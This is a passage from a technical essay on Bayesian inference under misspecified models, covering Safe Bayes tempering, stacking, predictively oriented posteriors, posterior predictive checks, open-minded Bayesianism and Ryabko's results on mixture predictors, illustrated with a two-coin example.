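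Suppose the two-coin learner uses η = 1 and sees a head, then a tail. After the head, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The mixture's log loss on the tail is −ln 0.375 = 0.981. The Safe Bayes score is 0.75 × 1.386 + 0.25 × 0.288 = 1.112. The score is never below the mixture's log loss, and equals it only if every hypothesis with nonzero weight gave the outcome the same probability.

A randomly drawn hypothesis cannot have a lower expected log loss than the best one in the class, so hypercompression does not improve this score. A very low learning rate also scores badly, because the learner stays too close to the prior. In the main experiment, the gap between the score and a correspondingly tempered version of the mixture's loss rose sharply at a learning rate of about 0.5. At 100 points, Safe Bayes chose a rate near 0.4 on most runs, and it also chose about 0.4 for the 100 points of the polynomial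 example.

With these rates, Safe Bayes predicted far better than ordinary Bayes and quickly found the model with four covariates. It needed about twice as many points as in the constant-noise experiment to reach the same squared error, which is reasonable when half the points carry almost no information. When the noise was constant, it did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes. In another experiment, where the learner always used all 50 covariates, Safe Bayes did better even with constant noise. The prior in that experiment favored coefficients much larger than the true ones, so a lower rate can also make up for a poor prior.

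Grünwald's 2012 theorem guarantees that Safe Bayes concentrates on the best hypothesis if the prior puts enough weight near it and the ratio between any two hypotheses' probabilities for the same outcome is bounded. Normal regression violates the second condition. The theorem also applies to the average of all the posteriors computed as data arrive, whereas most users would want the final one. The evidence for Safe Bayes in regression is therefore mainly experimental. In those experiments, one of the four versions of Safe Bayes, which fixes the noise variance in advance, sometimes did worse than ordinary Bayes.

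### Rules with other aims

Safe Bayes aims at good predictions from individual hypotheses. Other rules choose η so that the posterior has a suitable spread. Wu and Martin compare Safe Bayes with three of them:

- Holmes and Walker (2017) match the expected information gained from the data to what an ordinary update would gain if the model were true.
- Lyddon and colleagues (2019) match the posterior's spread to that of estimates obtained by refitting the model many times with random weights on the observations.
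- Syring and Martin (2019) match coverage directly. They draw new data sets from the observed points with replacement and compute a 95% posterior region for each. If more than 95% of the regions contain the original best-fitting parameter, they raise η; if fewer do, they lower it.

All four rules did well when the model was only mildly wrong. Wu and Martin then simulated regressions with four coefficients and noise that depended strongly on one covariate, using samples of 100 to 400 points. In the more severe cases, only coverage matching reached 95% coverage. It was designed to do this, but no one has proved that it always does. The four rules gave about equally accurate estimates. Because the regressions had so few coefficients, the comparison gives little evidence about the failure Safe Bayes was meant to prevent, in which the learner has too many models to choose from.

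In another test, the learner used logistic regression to estimate the threshold of improvement at which patients start to report that a treatment works. All four rules did poorly when the model was badly wrong. Wu and Martin then replaced the likelihood with a loss that depends directly on this threshold. With the new loss, coverage matching reached 95% coverage at every sample size, which no choice of η could achieve with the original likelihood. Safe Bayes chose rates that were too high, and its intervals missed the threshold too often.

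Miller and Dunson proposed coarsened posteriors in 2018. As Jewson describes them, the learner conditions on the data falling near the observed values instead of exactly on them, which leads to a form of tempering. The learner must still choose how large a distance to allow.

Cross-validation scores each learning rate η by how well it predicts data left out of the update. Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, put a prior on η and update it on held-out data. They use one score for prediction and another for estimating parameters, because the best rate depends on the goal. In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, choosing η by cross-validation worked well with squared error and very badly with log loss.

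Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, found a similar contrast in simulations where the learner omits a relevant covariate. As the sample grew, the rate chosen by Safe Bayes approached a constant, while the rate chosen by cross-validation with log loss fell roughly like 1/n. A likely reason is that the learner assumes a noise variance of 1, but the missing covariate raises the effective variance to 2, so a wider forecast scores better under log loss. η can widen the forecast only by keeping the posterior spread out, and in a large sample this has a noticeable effect only if η shrinks about as fast as 1/n.

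### Limits of a single rate

A learner with several parameters may need a different rate for each. Suppose it estimates two means, assuming a variance of 1 for both, and the true variances are 4 and 1. Setting η to 0.25 corrects the intervals for the first mean but makes those for the second twice as wide as they should be. Leaving η at 1 keeps the second mean's intervals correct, but the first mean's are then half as wide as they should be.

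In large samples, η also has little effect on predictions. According to Lee and colleagues, McLatchie and colleagues showed that, for bounded η, the predictive distribution approaches that of the single best-fitting parameter as the sample grows. For example, with a normal model of variance 1 and a flat prior on its mean, the predictive variance after n observations is 1 + 1/(nη). After 10,000 observations, it is 1.0001 for η = 1 and 1.001 for η = 0.1. The two rates are therefore hard to tell apart by their held-out predictions, even though the posterior interval for the mean is about three times as wide for η = 0.1. In the regression experiment, η did matter, because there were nearly as many coefficients as noisy points.

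Zafar and Nicholls (2024) choose the learning rate η with a posterior predictive check, which simulates new data from the fitted model and compares them with the real data. Their rule takes the smallest η at which the real data's log-likelihood is not unusually low. Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, analyses this rule for linear regression with normal noise. If the variance is known and the prior on the coefficients is flat, the posterior is centred on the least-squares fit for every η. The log-likelihood of each simulated data set, evaluated at the parameters that generated it, depends only on the simulated noise. The check therefore gives the same result for every η and cannot distinguish between rates.

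If the variance is unknown and the learner uses the standard uninformative prior, the result depends on η, the number of points and the number of coefficients, but not on the observed values. The rule's choice is therefore fixed before anyone collects data, and it is usually the smallest η on the grid. In Le's simulations with 80 points, the resulting 90% predictive intervals covered 97 to 99% of outcomes and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from η = 1 or from held-out data. The exact result does not hold for informative priors or other kinds of noise, but Le warns that the check is not guaranteed to be reliable there either.

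Lowering η too far also distorts the estimates. Ray and colleagues prove that, for models that meet their conditions, the posterior mean stops behaving like the best-fitting parameter when η falls to about 1/√n. In regression with a normal prior centred on zero, the prior shrinks the estimate towards zero by an amount of order 1/(nη), while the sampling error is of order 1/√n. If η is much larger than 1/√n, the shrinkage is negligible and the posterior mean is approximately normal around the right value. The shrinkage is similar in size to the sampling error when η is about 1/√n, and larger when η is below that. In the cross-validation simulations, η falls like 1/n, which is well below this threshold.

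The two-coin learner needs a rate about this low. On a fair coin, the tempered log odds are η × (heads − tails) × ln 3. After 10,000 tosses, the standard deviation of heads minus tails is 100. At one standard deviation, η = 0.1 gives odds of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to one, in favour of a false hypothesis. Bayes' rule gives 3¹⁰⁰ to one, which is far more extreme, but the tempered learner is still nearly certain. With a constant rate of 0.1, it becomes as overconfident as under Bayes' rule after 100 times as many tosses. η has to fall like 1/√n to keep the odds at one standard deviation from growing, and even then the favoured hypothesis changes at the same tosses as under Bayes' rule.

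Safe Bayes does not reliably find such a rate. Both hypotheses have the same expected log loss on every toss, so a randomly drawn hypothesis has that expected loss too, whatever the weights. Every η therefore has the same expected total score, and chance determines which one Safe Bayes selects. Over long sequences, η = 1 scores better than a rate near zero about half the time.

A large gap between the Safe Bayes score and the mixture's log loss is a sign that the model is wrong, even when no constant learning rate can fix the problem. Grünwald and van Ommen consider a fair coin and two hypotheses, under which the probability of heads is 0.2 or 0.8. They argue that the total gap grows like √n, much faster than a learner who believed the model would expect.

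### Contrived examples and real data

Grünwald and van Ommen largely accept the objection that nobody would meet data like those in their regression experiment, or that anyone who did would plot them, notice the many points at zero and change the model. They call their set-up "evilly chosen" and write that they do not know whether such severe cases occur in practice.

But the failure also occurred with several kinds of covariates and, to a lesser degree, when the easy points had a little noise of their own. A prior that other statisticians had recommended for regression avoided the problem at first, but failed badly once Grünwald and van Ommen increased the share of easy points. Noise that varies across the data is common, and it is hard to see on a plot when there are 50 covariates. In Wu and Martin's mildest case of varying noise, however, all four rules gave rates near 1, so moderate violations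 seem to do little harm when there are few coefficients.

There is little evidence from real data. Lee and colleagues report that their method chose optimal or nearly optimal settings in a large text-analysis problem, and Zafar and Nicholls reported promising results for a model of how words change meaning. These results suggest that the choice of η can matter in practice, but they are weak evidence that ordinary Bayes fails on real data as badly as it did in the regression experiment.

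The strongest sign of trouble outside simulations comes from biologists, who have found that Bayesian methods for reconstructing evolutionary trees often give overconfident posteriors. Yang conjectured in 2007 that this happens because, as in the two-coin example, the posterior strongly favours one of several equally bad hypotheses. If he is right, a constant learning rate below 1 would only delay the false certainty.

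## Combining wrong models by predictive performance

Safe Bayes scores each hypothesis separately, so hypotheses that forecast badly alone get no extra weight for forecasting well when averaged. If only the forecasts matter, a learner can instead choose the weights that make the average forecast best. For the two-coin learner facing a fair coin, the best forecast is the one it starts with, an equal average of two false hypotheses. Bayes' rule moves the learner away from this average, and a lower learning rate only slows the movement, because both weight each hypothesis by how well it forecasts alone.

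### Why Bayesian averaging ends with one model

Statisticians usually discuss averaging for models, where a model is a family of hypotheses with unknown parameters and a prior over them. One model might predict house prices from floor area, and another from distance to the city centre. In 1994 Bernardo and Smith distinguished three situations, which Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions (with Discussion)*, describe as follows:

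- M-closed: one of the models on the list generated the data, but the learner does not know which.
- M-complete: the true model is not on the list. The learner has a fuller model that it believes, but uses the list because its models are easier to compute with or explain.
- M-open: the true model is not on the list, and the learner cannot write it down for lack of time, knowledge or computing power.

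An embedded agent is typically in the M-open situation, even if it knows the right laws of physics.

Bayesian model averaging weights each model in proportion to its prior weight times its marginal likelihood, the probability the model gives to all the data, averaged over its prior on the parameters. This is the correct way to average in the M-closed case. In the other two cases, the weight eventually concentrates on the KL-closest model unless there is a tie, for the same reason that a posterior concentrates on the closest wrong hypothesis.

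The marginal likelihood also depends heavily on each model's priors. Yao and colleagues give the example of a parameter that probably lies between −1 and 1 and has a normal prior with standard deviation 10. Raising the standard deviation to 100 hardly changes the model's forecasts after fitting, but it divides the model's weight relative to the others by about 10.

### Stacking

Stacking chooses the weights by how well the models forecast together. Wolpert introduced it in 1992 for point predictions, and Yao and colleagues extended it to probability forecasts. It has two steps:

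1. For each model M_k and each observation yᵢ, fit the model to all the other observations, y₋ᵢ, and record the probability p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, M_k) that it then gives to yᵢ.
2. Among all weights that are non-negative and sum to one (a set called the simplex), choose those that maximize

Σᵢ ln [ Σ_k w_k · p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, M_k) ].

To forecast a new observation, the learner fits every model to all the data and averages their forecasts with these weights. Leaving out yᵢ matters because a flexible model could otherwise get a high weight by fitting the noise in the data used to score it.

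Stacking differs from Bayesian averaging mainly in the order of operations. Bayesian averaging multiplies each model's probabilities over the whole data set and then averages across models, as if one model had generated all the data. Stacking averages across models for each observation and then multiplies the results, as if a model were chosen afresh for each observation. Two models that each explain part of the data can therefore both keep substantial weight.

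Fitting every model n times takes a lot of computation, so Yao and colleagues fit each model once, draw parameter values from its posterior, and reweight the draws to remove the influence of yᵢ. They smooth the largest of these importance weights so that a few draws do not dominate. If a diagnostic shows that the approximation is unreliable for an observation, they refit the model without that observation.

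The two-coin hypotheses have no parameters to fit, so leaving out a toss doesn't change their predictions. With weight w on the 0.75 hypothesis, the averaged probability of heads is 0.25 + 0.5w, and stacking sets w so that this equals the observed frequency of heads whenever that frequency lies between 0.25 and 0.75. For 5,020 heads in 10,000 tosses, Bayes' rule gave odds of more than 10¹⁹ to one, while stacking gives weights of 0.504 and 0.496 and a forecast of 0.502. As the tosses of the fair coin accumulate, the weights approach one half each and the forecast approaches 0.5. If the coin instead lands heads with probability 0.9, stacking can't match it, because no average of the two hypotheses exceeds 0.75. Stacking then puts all the weight on the 0.75 hypothesis and has the same extra loss as Bayes' rule, 0.0725 nats per toss.

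### Simulations and real data

In the simplest simulation of Yao and colleagues, the data come from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1, and the eight candidates are normal distributions with variance 1 and integer means from 1 to 8. Bayesian averaging converges on the candidate with mean 3, whose expected log loss is 0.08 nats per observation higher than that of the true distribution. Putting weight 0.6 on mean 3 and 0.4 on mean 4 would reduce this excess to about 0.01 nats. No weights can match the true distribution exactly, because every mixture of these candidates is too wide or off-centre. Over 500 repetitions, stacking had a lower log loss than Bayesian averaging except in extremely small samples.

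They then fixed the sample size at 15 and added more and more copies of the candidate with mean 4. Each copy had its own share of the prior, so Bayesian averaging gave mean 4 more weight and forecast worse. Stacking hardly changed, because the copies added no new mixtures. A careful prior can also avoid this problem, but only if someone notices that the models are near-duplicates.

In a second simulation, all 15 predictors affected the outcome, but each of the 15 models contained only one. With samples of 5 to 200 points, stacking predicted better than all six alternatives, which included Bayesian averaging and choosing a single model. When the models were nested and the largest was true, nearly every method identified it in large samples, but Bayesian averaging did not. Yao and colleagues attribute this failure to the priors on the coefficients.

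Stacking could not recover the truth in the first of these regressions either, because the true outcome depends on the sum of all the predictors' effects, whereas a mixture of single-predictor models forecasts as if only one predictor had an effect at a time. Yao and colleagues hope that a long enough list of models will contain a good approximation, and they acknowledge that other ways of combining forecasts might do better.

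They also applied stacking to two real data sets. The first has 94 observations from US Senate elections and includes two highly correlated measures of how well a party's positions suit voters. In a regression on all the variables, one of these measures, the proximity advantage, had a coefficient of −3.05, which would mean that a party does worse by being closer to its voters. Bayesian averaging of 48 regressions, none of which included both measures, gave a coefficient of −0.22. Stacking the same regressions gave 0.00, because it put almost no weight on any model that included the proximity advantage.

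The second data set covers 3,020 households in Bangladesh whose wells contain arsenic, and the models predict which households switched to a safe well. Stacking combined eight logistic regressions, giving most of the weight to one with flexible curves for distance and arsenic level and negligible weight to the most complicated one. It also gave a weight of 0.09 to the simplest, which partly smoothed out an artefact of the flexible curves at short distances. Neither example compares forecasts on held-out data, so the paper's case for stacking over Bayesian averaging rests mainly on the simulations.

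Stacking can also combine several approximations to a single posterior. Fast approximations often capture only one of a posterior's peaks, and which one depends on where they start. Yao and colleagues show in a small example that stacking two such runs comes closer to the full posterior. A later extension, *hierarchical stacking*, lets the weights vary with the inputs, which helps when different models are better for different inputs.

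### A good average of badly fitting curves

In *Invited discussion to the paper "Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions"*, Grünwald and de Heide (2018) tested stacking on the regression in which half the points lie exactly at (0,0). With 50 points and 30 polynomial models, stacking's average curve differed from the true curve, though less than Bayesian averaging's did. Stacking needed around 80 points to do about as well as Safe Bayes, and Bayesian averaging needed around 120. They also report that de Heide found similar failures of Bayesian averaging in several real data sets in 2016.

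They acknowledge that their comparison may be biased, because the stacking software was unstable on many samples of this size and they drew new samples until its diagnostic looked good. But choosing a single model by leave-one-out log loss led to very similar overfitting, which supports their explanation.

The explanation is hypercompression. Leaving out a point does not prevent it, because each model's forecast for that point is still an average over the hypotheses inside the model. Grünwald and de Heide agree that stacking works well when the goal is low log loss, but the only such problems they know of are in data compression. Repeated betting is arguably another such problem, since log loss determines how fast a gambler's wealth grows. In most other uses, people also plot the fitted curve or use it to make decisions, and a low log loss is not enough for that.

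Stacking can use other scores. The original version, stacking of means, minimizes the squared error of the averaged point predictions, and this measures the curve's error directly. But in the simulation with eight normal candidates, many different weights gave the same mean, and the forecast distributions could have a strange shape. The learner therefore has to decide in advance what the forecasts are for.

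### Predictively oriented posteriors

Stacking produces one set of weights for a short list of models. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, apply a similar idea to all the hypotheses inside a model. They keep the variational form of Bayes' rule, with weights q and prior P, but change how it measures fit to the data:

| Posterior | Fit to the data | Penalty |
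|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | Σ_h q(h) · [ −Σᵢ ln h(xᵢ) ] | D(q ‖ P) |
| Predictively oriented | −Σᵢ ln [ Σ_h q(h) · h(xᵢ) ] | D(q ‖ P) |

Each posterior minimizes the sum of the terms in its row of the table. Bayes' rule averages the hypotheses' log losses, whereas the new rule takes the log loss of their averaged forecast. The Bayesian posterior concentrates because the average of the losses is lowest when all the weight is on the best hypothesis, and the penalty matters less as data accumulate. The loss of the averaged forecast may be lowest when q is spread out, and then the posterior stays spread out however much data there is. In the general version, any proper scoring rule can replace log loss, and a learning rate λₙ multiplies the average score per observation. The table corresponds to λₙ = n.

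McLatchie and colleagues illustrate this with a model of normal distributions with variance 1 and an unknown mean. When the data came from the model, the new posterior behaved much like a Gibbs posterior based on the same score. When the data came from three other sources, the Gibbs posterior still concentrated on one mean, while the new posterior spread over several and its forecasts matched the data much better.

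Suppose the hypotheses are normal distributions with variance 1 and different means, and the data are normal with mean 0 and variance 4. The Bayesian posterior concentrates on mean 0, so its forecasts have variance 1, and their expected log loss is 0.81 nats per observation higher than that of the true distribution. The predictively oriented posterior approaches a normal distribution over means with variance 3, so its forecasts have variance 3 + 1 = 4, matching the data. If the true variance is 0.25 instead, every average of the hypotheses has variance at least 1, so the best choice is to put all the weight on mean 0, as the Bayesian posterior does.

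Their main theorem requires independent data, a score that is convex in the forecast, a learning rate λₙ that grows roughly like √n, and some regularity conditions on the prior and the score. It compares the new posterior with a Gibbs posterior that uses the same score, and measures error by the divergence belonging to that score. For bounded scores and large enough n:

- If the model contains the truth, the new posterior's expected error exceeds the Gibbs posterior's by at most a constant times log(n)/√n.
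- If some average forecasts better than every single hypothesis, the new posterior has a strictly lower expected error, and the gap between it and the best average shrinks at the same rate.
- If some average equals the truth, which they call convex recovery, the new posterior's error itself shrinks to zero at this rate.

The theorem needs further restrictions for log loss, which is unbounded. In the two-coin class, a weighted average of the hypotheses can match a fair coin, but if the true bias is 0.9, no average beats the 0.75 hypothesis, so the new posterior offers no improvement. When no average equals the truth, the theorem also does not cover losses other than the chosen score, so the objection of Grünwald and de Heide still applies.

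One test on real data was a regression that predicts the redshifts of about 78,000 galaxies and quasars from their brightness in several bands. In ten-fold cross-validation, the new posterior had a lower log loss than the Bayesian one, and its predictive intervals had much better coverage. The Bayesian intervals were overconfident at nominal levels above 90% because redshifts have a longer tail than the model allows.

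A smaller example uses 5,988 putts by professional golfers and a logistic regression of success on distance. The new posterior for the effect of distance has two peaks, which McLatchie and colleagues suggest could reflect two groups of golfers. This interpretation is doubtful because each putt either succeeds or fails, so the score depends only on the average probability of success at each distance. A single curve of a different shape would fit just as well as two groups, so the peaks suggest only that one logistic curve is not enough.

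### Sampling from the new posterior

The new posterior has no explicit formula in general, because the weight of each hypothesis depends on what the others forecast. The 2025 method approximates it with a set of interacting particles, which requires a lot of computation and careful tuning. McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors*, give a simpler method. They take m copies of the model's parameters and sample them jointly from the density

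q(θ₁, …, θ_m) ∝ exp[ −m · λₙ · L(θ₁, …, θ_m) ] · π(θ₁) ⋯ π(θ_m),

where π is the prior density and L is the average score of the equally weighted mixture of the m copies. A computer can evaluate this density up to a constant, so standard Markov chain Monte Carlo works, with its existing tools for tuning and for checking convergence. Pooling the sampled values of all the copies gives an approximation to the predictively oriented posterior. Under the paper's conditions, its KL divergence from the exact posterior is at most of order λₙ/m, and the approximation adds a term of order 1/m to the bound on forecast error.

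With log loss, the joint density is a tempered posterior for a mixture of m equally weighted copies, with learning rate η = mλₙ/n. For example, 10,000 observations, λₙ = 100 and 100 copies give η = 1, so the method enlarges the hypothesis class to mixtures of 100 hypotheses and applies Bayes' rule as usual. McLatchie and colleagues argued in 2025 that the predictively oriented posterior still differs from a mixture model, because the prior and the conclusions concern the original model's parameters, which are easier to interpret.

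### Order, noise and change

The new posterior lacks the coherence that supports the variational form of Bayes' rule, so updating in steps can give a different result from updating on all the data at once. Suppose the two-coin learner minimizes the sum in the table's second row. After one head, the weight on the 0.75 hypothesis is about 0.70. If the learner takes these weights as its prior and then updates on a tail, the weight falls to about 0.47. Updating on both tosses together gives 0.5, and Bayes' rule gives 0.5 both ways. To get 0.5 with the new posterior, the learner has to keep its old data and solve the whole problem again, as it does with stacking. These requirements are a real drawback for an embedded agent with little memory.

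Stacking also needs enough data to estimate the leave-one-out probabilities. Yao and colleagues found these estimates poor when there were fewer than five observations per parameter, which can make the stacking weights unstable. They suggest an alternative that needs less computation: weight each model by the exponential of its total leave-one-out log score, and average these weights over many random reweightings of the observations. In their M-open simulations, this method did better than Bayesian averaging but worse than stacking.

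More data does not help if the future differs from the past. Suppose the two-coin learner sees 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, and then someone replaces it with a coin that lands heads with probability 0.75. After 1,000 tosses of the new coin, about 52% of all tosses are heads, so stacking forecasts heads with probability 0.52 and loses about 0.11 nats per toss compared with forecasting the true probability. By then, Bayes' rule has almost certainly put nearly all its weight on the 0.75 hypothesis, so its forecasts are nearly perfect. It was overconfident about the fair coin, but it adapts faster here because its odds depend on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails, not their ratio. A learner can also compute stacking weights from recent data alone, but it then has to choose how quickly to discard old data.

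Stacking weights reflect how much each model improves the combined forecast, so they should not be read as degrees of belief. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and two hypotheses put that probability at 0.55 and 0.95. The second is about a hundred times farther from the truth in KL divergence, and Bayes' rule soon gives it almost no weight. Stacking gives it a weight of about one eighth, because that raises the average forecast from 0.55 to the true value of 0.6.

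## Checking the model and enlarging the hypothesis class

Stacking helps only if some average of the hypotheses forecasts well. When the two-coin learner faces a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9, no average comes close, and the learner needs a hypothesis it does not have. A statistician would see that the model fits badly and write a better one. Bayes' rule does neither, because it only shifts probability among the hypotheses already in the class.

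### Comparing the data with simulations

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that much of the learning in applied statistics happens in these two steps. In social science, they write, every model in use is false, and an analyst with enough data could reject any of them. What matters is how a model fails and whether the failure spoils the conclusions. Their main tool for finding out is the posterior predictive check:

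1. Fit the model, which gives a posterior over its hypotheses.
2. Draw a hypothesis from the posterior and use it to simulate a data set of the same size as the real one. Repeat this many times.
3. Choose a statistic T that measures some feature of the data relevant to the conclusions, and compute it for the real data and for each simulation.
4. Find the share of simulations in which T is at least as large as in the real data. This share is a p-value. If it is close to zero, the fitted model would rarely produce data like the real ones.

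Suppose the two-coin learner has seen 10 heads in 20 tosses. Its posterior is evenly split, so about half of its simulated data sets have around 5 heads and the other half around 15. If T is the number of heads, the p-value is about one half and the check does not detect the error. If T measures how close the tosses come to an even split, only about 1% of the simulations are as even as the real data. A good p-value therefore means little unless the check could have detected the error.

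Gelman and Shalizi usually check models with graphs instead of p-values, because a graph also shows the direction of the misfit. In one of their examples, Gelman and King studied how redrawing electoral districts affects partisan bias in US state legislatures. They began with the standard model, in which redistricting shifts the bias by a constant amount. A plot showed that bias before an election predicted bias afterwards much better where nobody had redrawn the districts. After adding a term for this difference, they found that the main effect of redistricting was to reduce bias towards either party, which the first model could not represent.

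### Why a check is not an update

Posterior weights depend only on the ratios of the probabilities the hypotheses assigned to the evidence. If every hypothesis had assigned the evidence a million times less probability, the posterior would be the same, so it contains no information about whether the whole class fits badly. A predictive check can detect a bad fit without a rival model. Gelman and Shalizi compare this situation to physics around 1900, when Newtonian theory clearly had serious problems but nobody yet had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it.

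Some Bayesians reject such tests. Schervish argued in 1995 that anyone willing to consider models outside the class should add them to it and update as usual. Gelman and Shalizi reply that nobody can list all the distributions that might be correct. They also don't think it is enough to add one hypothesis meaning "none of the above". The learner would need the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, and even if someone could calculate it, including the hypothesis could change the posterior substantially.

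This reply seems right, but the statistician still has to think of the new model, which is the hardest part. In the redistricting study, the missing term was standard. Some statisticians also argue that posterior predictive checks have too little power to detect errors.

### Room for a late hypothesis

A newly proposed hypothesis needs a weight, but under the ordinary rule everything outside the original class has prior probability zero, which no evidence can raise. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New theory about old evidence*, illustrate this with a food inspector who tests five dishes for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. All five tests are positive. The odds for "careless" over "careful" rise by a factor of 3.2 million, but five positives had a probability of only 0.00032 even in a careless kitchen.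 She now suspects that her test strips are contaminated, which would make every result positive. If she had given all three hypotheses equal weight from the start, contamination would now have a probability of 0.9997.

Wenmackers and Romeijn call their extension of Bayes' rule open-minded Bayesianism. It adds a catch-all hypothesis, which covers everything that nobody has yet formulated, and Earman's term for creating a new hypothesis from it is "shaving off". They offer three versions:

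- In the vocal version, the catch-all has a prior weight τ with no numerical value, and the explicit hypotheses share the remaining 1 − τ. Their posteriors then contain unknown terms, but these cancel in the ratio between any two explicit hypotheses.
- In the silent version, all probabilities are conditional on the current class. A new hypothesis enters with any weight p the learner chooses, and the learner multiplies the old weights by 1 − p, which preserves their ratios.
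- The hybrid version is silent while evidence comes in. When a new hypothesis appears, the learner takes a prior for it out of the catch-all and works out the posterior it would have had if it had been present from the beginning.

None of these versions says when to look for a new hypothesis. Predictive checks could supply the signal.

### Whether old data should count

Suppose the two-coin learner has seen 5,020 heads in 10,000 tosses, has nearly all its weight on 0.75, and only now thinks of a fair coin. If the fair coin enters with weight 0.01, its odds start at 1 to 99. Its log-odds rise by 0.144 nats per toss on average, so it needs about ln 99 / 0.144 = 32 further tosses to reach even odds. If the 0.01 is instead a retroactive prior, the old tosses count too. The fair coin gave them about e¹⁴¹⁶ times as much probability as the 0.75 hypothesis did, so it immediately receives nearly all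 the weight.

Letting old data count allows the inspector to use her good evidence about her strips, but it also allows someone to construct a hypothesis to fit the data. A hypothesis that lists the 10,000 tosses exactly as they fell, and predicts tails forever after, gives the old data probability one. Even with a retroactive prior of 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰, it would outweigh the fair coin.

*On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) shows that continually adding hypotheses can prevent the learner from ever settling on the truth. All the versions of open-minded Bayesianism it studies converge if new hypotheses stop arriving after the true one has entered, but none guarantees convergence if false ones keep coming. In one example, a coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and the learner already has the true hypothesis. New hypotheses that are certain of tails on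 the next toss keep arriving, and each gets a little more than a tenth of the weight, so the forecast for tails repeatedly rises above its true value of 0.1. With retroactive priors, a new hypothesis can reach that weight from a much smaller prior. After only ten typical tosses, one that fits all of them perfectly needs a prior of about 1/200.

Their remedy caps the total prior weight of all new hypotheses and treats each one as if it had predicted the old data as well as the learner did, so old data neither help nor hurt it. The two-coin learner still has to wait its 32 tosses, although it already has overwhelming evidence for a fair coin. This is wasteful, but the loss is limited. If a hypothesis enters with weight 0.01 and no later arrivals dilute that weight, the learner's total log loss is at most 4.6 nats higher than if it had switched to the hypothesis at once. The rule may also suit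 a learner with little memory, since the learner does not have to keep old data to score new hypotheses.

Earman complained that shaving off gives later theories ever smaller priors, and the limit brings this problem back. Suppose the reserve is 0.1 and each new hypothesis takes half of what remains. The tenth enters with a weight of about 0.0001, and if it were the fair-coin hypothesis, it would need about 64 tosses instead of 32. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid the problem by leaving the catch-all's weight indefinite, but then nothing clearly limits how much weight new hypotheses can take.

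### All computable hypotheses at once

A more ambitious solution is to start with a class large enough to contain every reasonable hypothesis. In the 1960s Solomonoff proposed a prior over all computable hypotheses, which gives a hypothesis H a weight of about 2^(−K(H)), where K(H) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes H. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents this as a formal solution to the problem of new hypotheses. A newly noticed hypothesis gets the weight it should have had all along, and old evidence counts in full.

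The prior also prevents a program from gaining an advantage by memorizing the data. A program that lists 10,000 random tosses has to contain them, so it is about 10,000 bits long and its prior weight is about 2^(−10,000). It gives the data 2^(10,000) times as much probability as a fair coin does, so the two factors cancel.

However, a learner that uses this prior is not in the class. If a program could compute the learner's forecasts, another program could use them to play the opponent that defeats any forecasting rule by always choosing the less probable symbol. The resulting sequence would be computable, and the learner's total log loss on it would grow without limit. But the prior gives that sequence positive weight, which keeps the loss bounded. So no program can compute the forecasts, and a world that contains such a learner may match none of its hypotheses.

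### What mixtures can and cannot do

Two theorems by Daniil Ryabko bear on whether a very large class is worth having if the learner's best possible forecasts from it are still poor. Both measure a predictor by its long-run loss, the average extra log loss per observation compared with a predictor that knows the true probabilities.

In *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, Ryabko (2016) considers a learner who knows that the truth lies in some class, which can be any set of processes. He proves that, for every such class, some weighted average of countably many of its members achieves the smallest worst-case loss over the class that any predictor can achieve. So if the class contains the truth, Bayes' rule with a suitable prior is as good as any other predictor by this standard.

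One of his examples is the class of all sequences of 0s and 1s in which the long-run share of 1s is one third. Each hypothesis predicts one such sequence with certainty. A predictor that always gives a 1 probability one third loses 0.637 nats per symbol, and no predictor can guarantee less. A mixture of the hypotheses does just as well, because these sequences have only about e^(0.637n) typical beginnings of length n. The mixture can include one hypothesis for each beginning and give it a weight of about e^(−0.637n).

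The other theorem covers the case where the class need not contain the truth and the learner only has to match the best hypothesis in it. In *Things Bayes can't do* (2016), Ryabko constructs a class in which every mixture fails at this, although another predictor succeeds. The class has one hypothesis for each sequence x of the kind just described. As long as the data follow x, the hypothesis assigns probability 1/3 to the symbol 1 and 2/3 to the symbol 0. If the data depart from x, it predicts 2 forever.

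Suppose the data are exactly one of these sequences. The hypothesis built on that sequence loses 0.637 nats per symbol, and so does the simple predictor that always gives a 1 probability one third. A mixture does worse for two reasons:

- After n symbols, only hypotheses whose sequence begins like the data still count. Their combined prior weight is typically about e^(−0.637n), because the mixture has to spread its weight over all the possible beginnings.
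- Each of these hypotheses gave the data a probability of only about e^(−0.637n).

The mixture's probability for the data is the product of the two, so it loses about 1.27 nats per symbol on average over the sequences, whatever the prior. Guessing uniformly among the three symbols would lose only 1.10. Yet a predictor that averages the simple one with two others, one of them for data that eventually contain only 2s, matches every hypothesis in the class on any data, up to an extra loss per symbol that tends to zero. Ryabko argues that other ways of combining hypotheses also fail here, because each hypothesis already gives the data so little probability that any further penalty is too much.

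If the learner adds the certain hypotheses from the earlier example, the class contains the truth again, and some mixture loses only 0.637 nats per symbol. Ryabko therefore advises taking a class large enough to contain the process that generates the data, even if this makes the best worst-case loss greater than zero. With a smaller class, every combination of the hypotheses may do worse than the best single hypothesis.

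An earlier paper, *On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases* (Ryabko, 2010), adds some weight to this advice. It considers stationary processes, whose statistics do not change over time. A single predictor can have long-run loss that goes to zero whenever the data come from any stationary process, but no predictor can match the best stationary hypothesis on arbitrary data. For processes with finite memory, both goals are achievable.

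### Putting the learner back in its class

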